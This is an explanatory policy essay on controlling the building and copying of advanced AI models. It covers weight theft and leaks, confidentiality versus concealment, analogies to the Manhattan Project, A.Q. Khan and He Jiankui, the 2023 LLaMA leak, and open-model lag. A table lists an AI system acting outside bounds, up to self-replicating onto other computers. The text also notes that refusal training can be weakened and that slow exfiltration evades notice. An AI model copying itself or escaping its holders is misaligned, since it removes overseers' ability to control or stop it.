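# Controlling who can build and copy advanced AI systems: secrecy, theft and the loss of institutional control

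## What it means to control the making and copying of AI systems

Control over advanced AI systems is a problem for both computer security and public policy. Someone may build a powerful system without the knowledge or consent of the people meant to oversee such work, or may copy, steal or borrow an existing one and run it outside anyone's authority. Governments had similar worries about nuclear weapons, but the most valuable part of an AI system is a computer file rather than a heavy object containing rare material.

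Secrecy is the usual protection for valuable files, but the measures that keep thieves out of a laboratory also keep regulators and the public from seeing what goes on inside it.

### What a model consists of

Advanced AI systems run on large neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make these systems. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the network on this data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of its connections. Developers then refine the network through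 post-training, which needs less computing power and uses worked examples and rewards for good answers.

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each of its connections. Once training ends, they hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time, so a frontier model from 2023 is far from the frontier in 2026.

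A developer also has an architecture (the plan of the network before training begins), code, training data, chips, and knowledge of what works. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, compared several of these as targets in a study of how to protect weights from theft. The architecture is hard to protect because an engineer can memorise it and many employees need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so others can get them too. The weights are more valuable to a thief because they combine the results of all the other inputs. They are also easier to guard, because they fill terabytes of storage and most staff can do their work through an interface that never exposes them.

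The value of know-how is harder to estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, artificial training data and other work. A rival who learned which ideas had worked could, in principle, avoid much of that spending. Such a follower should then spend a larger share of its R&D computing budget on final runs, so Denain and Wu checked two smaller Chinese companies. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

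Chips are the only ingredient of advanced AI that nobody can copy over a network. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. This makes chips an obvious starting point for a government that wants to influence who can make advanced AI. Chip controls do much less to stop someone from using a copied model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

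### How long a copy takes

The gap between making and copying is easy to calculate. Take a model with one trillion weights and store each weight in one byte. One trillion is a reasonable round number: Stanford HAI finds that the largest reported counts have stayed near it for three years, though the leading companies have stopped reporting theirs and the true figures may be higher. The size of the file is then

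10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits.

A line with a capacity of 1 gigabit per second, which is ordinary for an office, carries 10⁹ bits each second, so the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Storing each weight in two bytes doubles the time. A model ten times as large would take most of a day. RAND counts the size of the file as a help to defenders because large transfers are easier to notice, so a careful thief would go slowly. Sending the same terabyte over a hundred days would take less than one megabit per second, which is not much traffic for a large company's network.

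Training a leading model now takes at least about 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's figures. That is 2,400 hours, over a thousand times as long as the copy takes.

The difference in cost is even larger. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI calculated that the hardware and energy cost of final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Those figures exclude failed experiments and staff.

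Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At least an estimated $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. These sums cover many models, and the quarterly figure also includes computing for paying customers, so they don't show the price of any one model. They do show how well funded a developer must be to keep competing. By contrast, someone who steals a model pays for a network connection and the computers to run the copy. RAND estimated in 2024 that running it would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words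 of text.

### The argument for control

The case for treating copies and secret projects as a public danger, rather than as a private loss to the developer, rests on four premises:

1. Few organisations can build a frontier model, but many could run a copy of one.
2. An institution can oversee only the systems that it knows of and holds.
3. Many safeguards belong to the developer's service and do not travel with the weights.
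4. Nobody can recall a copy.

If all four are true, control has to come early. A single lapse at one company can permanently give a capability, without most of its protections, to people nobody chose. An overseer who never learned that the system existed can't prevent that lapse.

The claim that few can build advanced AI systems is well supported at the frontier of computing power, where Epoch AI counted five laboratories in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The claim is weaker below that level. MiniMax's computing budget for research and development was only $141 million over a year, and Bengio and colleagues report that cheaper training methods increasingly let less wealthy groups develop powerful systems. The claim that many could run a copy also needs qualifying. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture,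 and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early policy paper on these concerns, points out that frontier models seldom run on consumer machines. The "many" are therefore companies, governments and well-funded criminal groups that can rent or buy sufficiently powerful hardware.

Institutional control is the ability of a developer or a state to know that an AI system exists, to decide who uses it, and to stop it. The second and third abilities depend on the first, because a regulator cannot restrict or stop a model it does not know about, even if it has full legal power over every registered model. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and protect most advanced models, and least of all about companies' own internal use of them. In an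 Anthropic statement of July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

Some safeguards are part of the product built around a model, while others are in the model itself. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that combines several models with other software. Such a product may include filters that block harmful requests and answers, and the developer's staff can watch for abuse and close accounts. None of these safeguards apply to someone who runs the weights alone on private machines. Post-training can also give a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. This tendency is stored in the weights, so it remains when they are copied, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training. Researchers may find safeguards that are harder to remove.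 Anthropic mentions its work with the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make published weights safer.

It is practically impossible to recall a copied model, but how much this matters depends on its use. A stolen model loses its commercial edge within a year or two as rivals overtake it, but it can still do harm for as long as defenders have no answer to it. Defenders can often patch software flaws. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while the defence takes years.

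The four premises justify strict control only if the model is also dangerous enough to be worth the trouble, a condition they leave unstated. RAND excludes from its study any model whose weights are not critical to secure.

### The proliferation problem

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues used this reasoning to argue for regulation. They came from universities and policy institutes as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They used "frontier AI" in a narrower sense than usual, for highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread, which they called the proliferation problem.

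Anderljung and colleagues write that models spread through open release, reproduction by others, and theft, which can happen before the developer deploys the model. They give several examples. Nvidia published StyleGAN, a program that generates photorealistic faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts using its pictures appeared the same year. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group published a comparable model two years later. DeepMind took about seven months to surpass OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, using sample answers from another OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues warn that these cases are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or useful.

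None of those four cases involved a stolen file. If competitors commonly match a new result within one or two years, as the paper says they did, even perfect protection of the weights only delays them. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time, for example whether they finish testing the model or prepare defences against it. The paper compares this to security researchers keeping quiet about a flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it.

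The dangers also compound, because abilities can go unnoticed and a developer may learn only after a model has spread that it never should have. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to see into development early through registration, reporting, monitoring and legal protection for whistleblowers, backed by enforcement powers and perhaps licences. Some of the paper is now dated. It put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and it gave only a tentative figure for the computing threshold above which the rules would apply. Governments have since tried using such thresholds.

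### How control is lost, and whose

The three routes in that paper do not cover everything that can go wrong. Sorting the possibilities by what happens in each one gives a longer list.

| How control is lost | What happens | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned creation | Someone builds a system without the knowledge or consent of the institution entitled to decide on it, whether employer, regulator or treaty body | A new system, which need never leave the building |
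| Leak | A person with permission to hold the weights passes them on or posts them | Full working copies |
| Theft | An intruder or a dishonest employee takes weights, code or documents | A working copy, or the know-how to build a similar model |
| Imitation | A rival trains a model on another model's outputs (distillation) or rebuilds it from known ideas | Some of the same abilities, without the original weights |
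| Misuse of access | A customer, employee or intruder uses the model in ways its holder forbids | Forbidden use, for as long as the access lasts |
| Action outside bounds | The AI system itself does something that nobody authorised, up to setting up a working copy of itself on other computers (self-replication) | Anything from a stray action to a running copy with no human holder |

Misuse of access is the easiest of these to recover from, because the developer still has the model and can cut the user off. Imitation is hard to stop without going out of business, because others can train on the answers a company sells. However, Bengio and colleagues note that this kind of training, called distillation, needs an existing stronger model to learn from, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward. Unlike with the others, better security does nothing to prevent unsanctioned creation and may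 make it easier, because the person doing it is the one who controls access.

It also matters whose control is at stake, because the developer, the state and the public each have some claim to it, and one event can affect them in opposite ways. If a company releases an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the company gives up control voluntarily, but neither it nor any government can then stop the model's use. If the company instead keeps a powerful new model for its own staff and tells nobody, it has complete control while the state has none. If a government then finds out and orders the company to switch the model off, control passes from the developer to the state, but the public may be no better informed than before. The public always exercises its control indirectly, through elections, courts, journalism and independent research, all of which depend on information.

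### Confidentiality and concealment

A developer that guards its weights and the layout of its servers from thieves and rivals is practising confidentiality. If it also fails to tell a regulator about a model that it must report by law, that is concealment, because it is keeping information from people with a right to oversee it. The two look the same from outside, since the developer discloses nothing in either case.

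In difficult cases, whether withholding information amounts to concealment depends on who has a right to it. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. A company can defend this as protecting trade secrets, but Stanford HAI also observes that it limits outside researchers' ability to reproduce results, audit development and check claims about safety. Those researchers mostly have no right to the information. Bengio and colleagues describe most efforts at managing AI risk as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write some practices into law. A new law could therefore turn a company's existing secrecy into concealment.

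RAND encountered the same tension in its work on security. Developers cannot responsibly share some details of their defences, but if only a company's own security team has seen its plan, nobody else can judge a risk that they also bear. RAND proposes a common scale of security levels, which would let a company tell a government roughly how strong an attacker it could withstand without describing its defences. The reporting duties that Anderljung and colleagues favour similarly inform the regulator but not the public. Both ideas seem sensible, but a statement about security is worth little unless somebody independent can verify it, and each additional inspector who learns enough to do so increases the risk of a leak.

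### The objection from concentrated power

Many critics think the argument for control should trouble its supporters, because if only a handful of organisations can build frontier models, restricting access to the weights leaves that handful in charge of them, with government oversight at best. Outsiders would have to take much on trust, since a researcher who holds the weights can examine a model in ways that a paying customer cannot. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted tighter handling of the most capable models, call open release an important public good, partly because it helps the public hold developers to account.

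Motives are also under suspicion. Companies that sell access to closed-weight models, whose weights they keep private, stand to gain from official scrutiny of open-weight ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes. Anthropic replies that it has never asked for a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It still has a commercial interest, as do the chipmakers and software companies on the other side.

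People disagree about two underlying questions. The first is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may well differ between software and biology. The second is whether outsiders can scrutinise a model properly without possessing it. If independent inspectors could get deep access on the developer's premises, with a right to publish what they found, tight control of the weights would reduce accountability much less. If they get in only when the company invites them, and see only what it chooses to show, the critics' complaint is largely correct.

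## Earlier cases: atomic secrets and gene-edited babies

Two older technologies suggest how much institutions can withhold and from whom. The US government treated the atomic bomb as a secret that rival states would try to steal. The methods for editing a human embryo were public by 2018, so the authorities relied on scientists to ask permission before using them.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

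The Manhattan Project, an American programme joined by Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, relied on compartmentalisation, telling each person only what their task required. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

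The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the bomb's designers worked in an isolated laboratory at Los Alamos because officials feared that secrets would leak too easily from universities. Groves first planned to put the designers in uniform, according to the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, didn't much mind the uniforms, but he insisted that physicists needed to talk to each other to solve hard problems. He partly got his way, and the senior scientists held weekly colloquia. The compromise also meant that a disloyal physicist at Los Alamos could learn far more than a disloyal worker at one of the factories.

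Leaks were still common. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), a summary of the project's official security history by the Federation of American Scientists, reports over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, after several Protestant clergymen in the South had preached about the energy in uranium, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. According to the official history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, motives that would not stop someone with other loyalties from passing on secrets.

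The project also hid its budget and told Congress as little as possible. This secrecy worked better against Congress than against Soviet intelligence. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into war spending, agreed to the Secretary of War's request not to investigate one of the project's plants. He got his first full briefing on the project in April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow in October 1941.

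### What Klaus Fuchs gave away

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, released him, recruited him to their bomb project in 1941 and made him a citizen in 1942. He soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, where he had authorized access to much of what he passed on. He handed over a description of the plutonium bomb, including a sketch, and figures on American production that Soviet analysts could use to estimate the size of the arsenal. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, of which he served nine. He told a colleague who visited him in custody that no one country should own atomic knowledge.

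Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and the physicists then worked through them independently. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that this gave Kurchatov a great reputation for scientific intuition. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly.

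Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project vary. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which implies that the spies together saved two or three years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, put the figure at one or two years at most in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). For Fuchs alone, History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports a recent estimate of six months to two years, and a Nuclear Museum profile gives one to two years. Fuchs himself guessed at least one year. The witnesses were hardly neutral, since Soviet scientists and intelligence officers later quarrelled over who deserved the credit.

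A year or two mattered a good deal in the late 1940s, but designing the bomb wasn't the slowest part of the work. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, and about half of them were mining uranium or looking for it. Holloway also describes a Soviet team that found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, so it may have helped the project about as much as a very good spy.

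Control of the raw material did not last either. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The next year, Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear work under a civilian commission and created a legal category, "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission had cleared the data for publication. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. An ordinary government document becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection.

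In 1979 the journalist and anti-nuclear activist Howard Morland tested the idea. Without a security clearance, he worked out the secret principle behind the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about the weapons. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, prepared to print his article, the Department of Energy asked it to cut parts. The magazine refused, so the government sued.

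American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that the harm would be grave enough. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless barred Morland's article in March 1979, reasoning that wrongly delaying an article was a smaller mistake than allowing one that might contribute to nuclear war.

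The ban lasted about six months. A researcher for the defence found sensitive weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article. No appeals court ruled, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule would survive a constitutional challenge.

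The lawsuit also did some of the damage it was meant to prevent, because the government signalled that Morland was broadly right by fighting so hard. If one amateur could reconstruct the idea, a foreign weapons laboratory surely could. But a government that wanted a bomb still had to obtain the material and do the engineering, and there is no public evidence that any country has a hydrogen bomb because of the article. American law has no born-secret category for AI, although the government has applied export law to models.

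### The insider who became a supplier

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco. Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company, enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Khan translated technical documents for his employer and spent time at the Urenco plant. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. He went home at the end of 1975 with copied designs and a list of the firms that supplied the parts.

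The list may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan bought components from some of the same European suppliers, often legally, because export rules restricted complete machines more than parts. Even with this head start, Pakistan could not make a weapon until the 1980s by most accounts, up to a decade or so after Khan left. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

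From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in several countries and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

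A company that checks only whether employees are selling secrets to an enemy might have missed Khan in his first years, because he had no buyer when he was hired. After the theft, Urenco could not control whom he supplied. But every customer still had to buy or build thousands of centrifuges and make them work. Libya never did, and inspectors found much of its equipment still in boxes.

### The missing permission

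He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, produced gene-edited babies when very few of his colleagues thought anyone should yet do so. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and his team edited their embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. They aimed to disable a gene called CCR5, which most strains of HIV rely on to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in the autumn of 2018, and another gave birth to a third edited child in 2019. Clinics could already stop a father's HIV from reaching his child by washing the sperm, so there was little medical case for the experiment. The edits in the twins did not exactly match the natural mutation he wanted to imitate.

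The main barrier to He Jiankui's work was ethics review. His application carried the approval of a committee at a private hospital, but the hospital denied giving it and suspected that the signatures were forged. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that he had forged the review documents, raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so other men gave blood samples in place of the fathers, who had HIV. He was on unpaid leave from his university, which said it knew nothing of the work.

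Several scientists abroad knew something about He Jiankui's project. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, said he was present when some of the participants gave consent, although his lawyers later denied that he had done research on human subjects. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to be kept informed, but he stayed on as an adviser until the news broke. Three Stanford researchers had also heard about the plans, and a university review later cleared them of misconduct. None of them raised a public alarm. It wasn't obvious whom they should have told, or that any rule required them to tell anyone.

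The story came out because He Jiankui wanted recognition. In November 2018, after the twins' birth, he entered the trial in a public Chinese registry. A reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published it days before He Jiankui was due to speak at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong. The Associated Press, which had been preparing its own article with his cooperation, reported the births within hours.

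In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, received lighter sentences. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such work since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. In 2021 China changed its criminal law to make implanting an edited human embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison. The World Health Organization set up a registry of genome-editing research, and in 2021 its advisers recommended a confidential way to report suspect work. This might have helped the scientists who had heard about He Jiankui's plans, but not the hospital, which said it had never approved the study.

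### Where the comparison with AI holds

A rival who steals AI know-how still needs chips, which are scarce, much as those who used the know-how Fuchs and Khan took still needed uranium. Judging by the nuclear record, stealing know-how would save a competent rival a year or two and an incompetent one much less.

The comparison fails for weights, because a thief who copies them has the finished product. Fuchs's sketch was only a plan for a bomb that thousands of people still had to build, and Khan's customers needed new machines for every plant. Fissile material is also hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it and measure its radiation. Nobody can count the copies of a file this way, and nothing appears to be missing after a theft because the owner still has the original.

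Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how they are used. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the argument that the nuclear field has no equivalent to releasing a general capability that anyone can use and improve. Governments never planned to give nuclear weapons to the public, so secrecy deprived people of few direct benefits, whereas companies build AI models to sell to as many people as possible.

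The embryo case is a better guide to what could happen in a laboratory that already has the chips than to training a frontier model from scratch, which takes far more money and equipment than one scientist can quietly raise. A small team inside a well-equipped laboratory could train or modify a model without proper approval, or mislead reviewers about it, while colleagues who hear rumours assume that someone else has checked. A company that means to keep the model for its own use would also have no reason to announce it at a conference.

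### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the atomic story and proposed that the US government build advanced AI itself, or take charge of those who do. In "Situational Awareness", a June 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI systems could match human researchers by about 2027. He argued that such systems would decide the military balance between states, and that private laboratories could not protect them from Chinese espionage. He therefore expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028, with a core team working in a secure facility. He suggested that the companies might work with the government as defence contractors do, and did not think it had to nationalise them outright.

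Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commission wanted public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. The recommendation was mostly about speed and funding and did not itself demand secrecy, which Aschenbrenner had argued for much more directly.

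Critics reply that a secret project would remove what public oversight there is and give a few people extraordinary power. Congress would fund work that most of its members could not inspect, as it did during the war, when Senator Truman could not get answers about the bomb project even while he was investigating war spending. Outside researchers would lose their access to the models, and employees who saw something wrong could go to prison for telling a journalist. A government with a large lead in AI might also use the technology at home, for surveillance or against political opponents, and the people affected might never learn what it had.

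Aschenbrenner answers that the alternative is also alarming. He would rather trust a government with courts, elections and an established chain of command than a chief executive whose private company holds a decisive weapon. Gibbons partly supports both sides. She points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, and that the heads of AI companies now also make decisions that could eventually harm millions. A state project could just move those decisions from several executives to one president, unless Congress wrote real limits into the law that created it.

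The security argument is also weaker than it looks. State counter-intelligence would probably stop many thieves who could get into a company, but the original Manhattan Project had an army guarding it and an employee still leaked its bomb design. The project also provoked Stalin into turning a small research effort into a crash programme after Hiroshima. According to Holloway, whose view Carnegie Quarterly reports, Stalin saw more danger in the American monopoly than in the bomb itself. An openly declared American race to AGI could have the same effect on China. But Holloway doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb in advance would have stopped him from wanting one, so openness might not prevent a race either.

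By autumn 2026 the government had adopted more of the language of these proposals than their substance. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and that November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, citing the news agency UPI, puts its budget at $1 billion, half of it from Japan. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter. The programme is also very different from Los Alamos, because it involves a foreign partner and universities and has a published order. A separate order in 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to review new models before release, but left participation voluntary.

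The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), thinks the label is misleading because the main actors today are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. Most of the funding is private. Some on the left see this as a reason to take the companies over. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for nationalising them, partly because he sees them embedding themselves in the security state. Public ownership of that kind need not be secret, but someone would still have to oversee the new owner.

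Fist, Khan and colleagues make a more modest proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Two of them work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Their plan would give the government and the public more information about how far companies have automated AI research, while avoiding new regulatory mechanisms that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. The plan would leave the models in private hands, so it won't satisfy Ackerman or anyone who thinks a company cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service. But it can start before anyone settles the argument about ownership, and a government that later decided to take over a laboratory would need the same information.

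## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the argument over open weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA, with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. They outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

OpenAI let people use its best models only through its own service. Meta instead offered researchers LLaMA's weights to keep on their own computers. Applicants from universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations had to accept a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said it would approve them case by case, CyberScoop reported.

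### How the weights got out

About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights. BitTorrent is a file-sharing network in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so no central computer has to hold it. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second office connection can transfer in about 17 minutes.

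Copies soon appeared on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and Meta sent takedown requests. In one notice, quoted by Vice, Meta called a user's copy an unauthorised distribution and an infringement of copyright. That copy went offline, but the torrent stayed up. Takedown notices work on companies that host files and can be sued, but BitTorrent users share files directly between their own computers, so there is no host company to notify. Bengio and colleagues think removal from the big hosting sites still stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

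The licence had a similar weakness, because it bound only the people who had accepted it, and anyone could download the torrent without doing so. Meta could still claim copyright, although in 2023 no court had decided whether copyright covers a model's weights.

The licence did restrain researchers with reputations to protect. A group including researchers at Berkeley built a chatbot called Vicuna from LLaMA and at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the originals from Meta or from the torrent. The Stanford team that spent under $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT also started from LLaMA. It took down the public demonstration of its model, Alpaca, soon after launch.

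### Leak or theft

Futurism thought the person who posted the link was most likely someone to whom Meta had given early access. But there were other ways to get the files. When The Verge asked a programmer who goes by shawwn about repackaging the 4chan download, he replied that he had got the weights from Facebook itself.

In a leak, unlike a theft, the person who releases the copy had permission to hold it. An employee who is allowed to use a model at work but secretly copies its weights onto a private drive commits theft, because that permission doesn't cover keeping a copy. Meta allowed approved researchers to keep copies of LLaMA, so if one of them posted it, that was a leak. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' finding that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025.

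The two need different precautions. Better security at Meta's data centres would not have stopped an approved researcher from sharing the files. Meta could have chosen its recipients more strictly, but with enough recipients somebody was always likely to break the rules. It would have been safer to keep the weights and let researchers work with them remotely, though this would have ruled out some kinds of research that need the weights themselves.

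In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and whether it had considered remote access instead. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a relative in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

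The letter contained little evidence of actual harm. Its examples were people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's tendency to give wrong or troubling answers. The senators also accepted much of the case for openness, including the arguments that it lets outsiders find flaws and might keep a few companies from dominating the field.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

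Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence with some restrictions on use. The leak may have made this decision easier, because Meta could see that it had caused no catastrophe. But according to the senators, Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success, so Meta might have published Llama 2 even without the leak.

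Epoch AI's records show that developers in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates had published models by 2026. The most capable came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Meta had become more cautious by then and offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through its own service.

### How far behind open models are

Keeping a model's weights private restricts access to its capabilities only until an open-weight model catches up. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured this delay in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged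 four months. It averaged six months when they required the open model to have the higher score outright.

Other groups have measured how far particular Chinese models lag behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in CAISI (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3.

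| Who measured | What they measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's result is a range because AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

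The true gap may be larger. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests.

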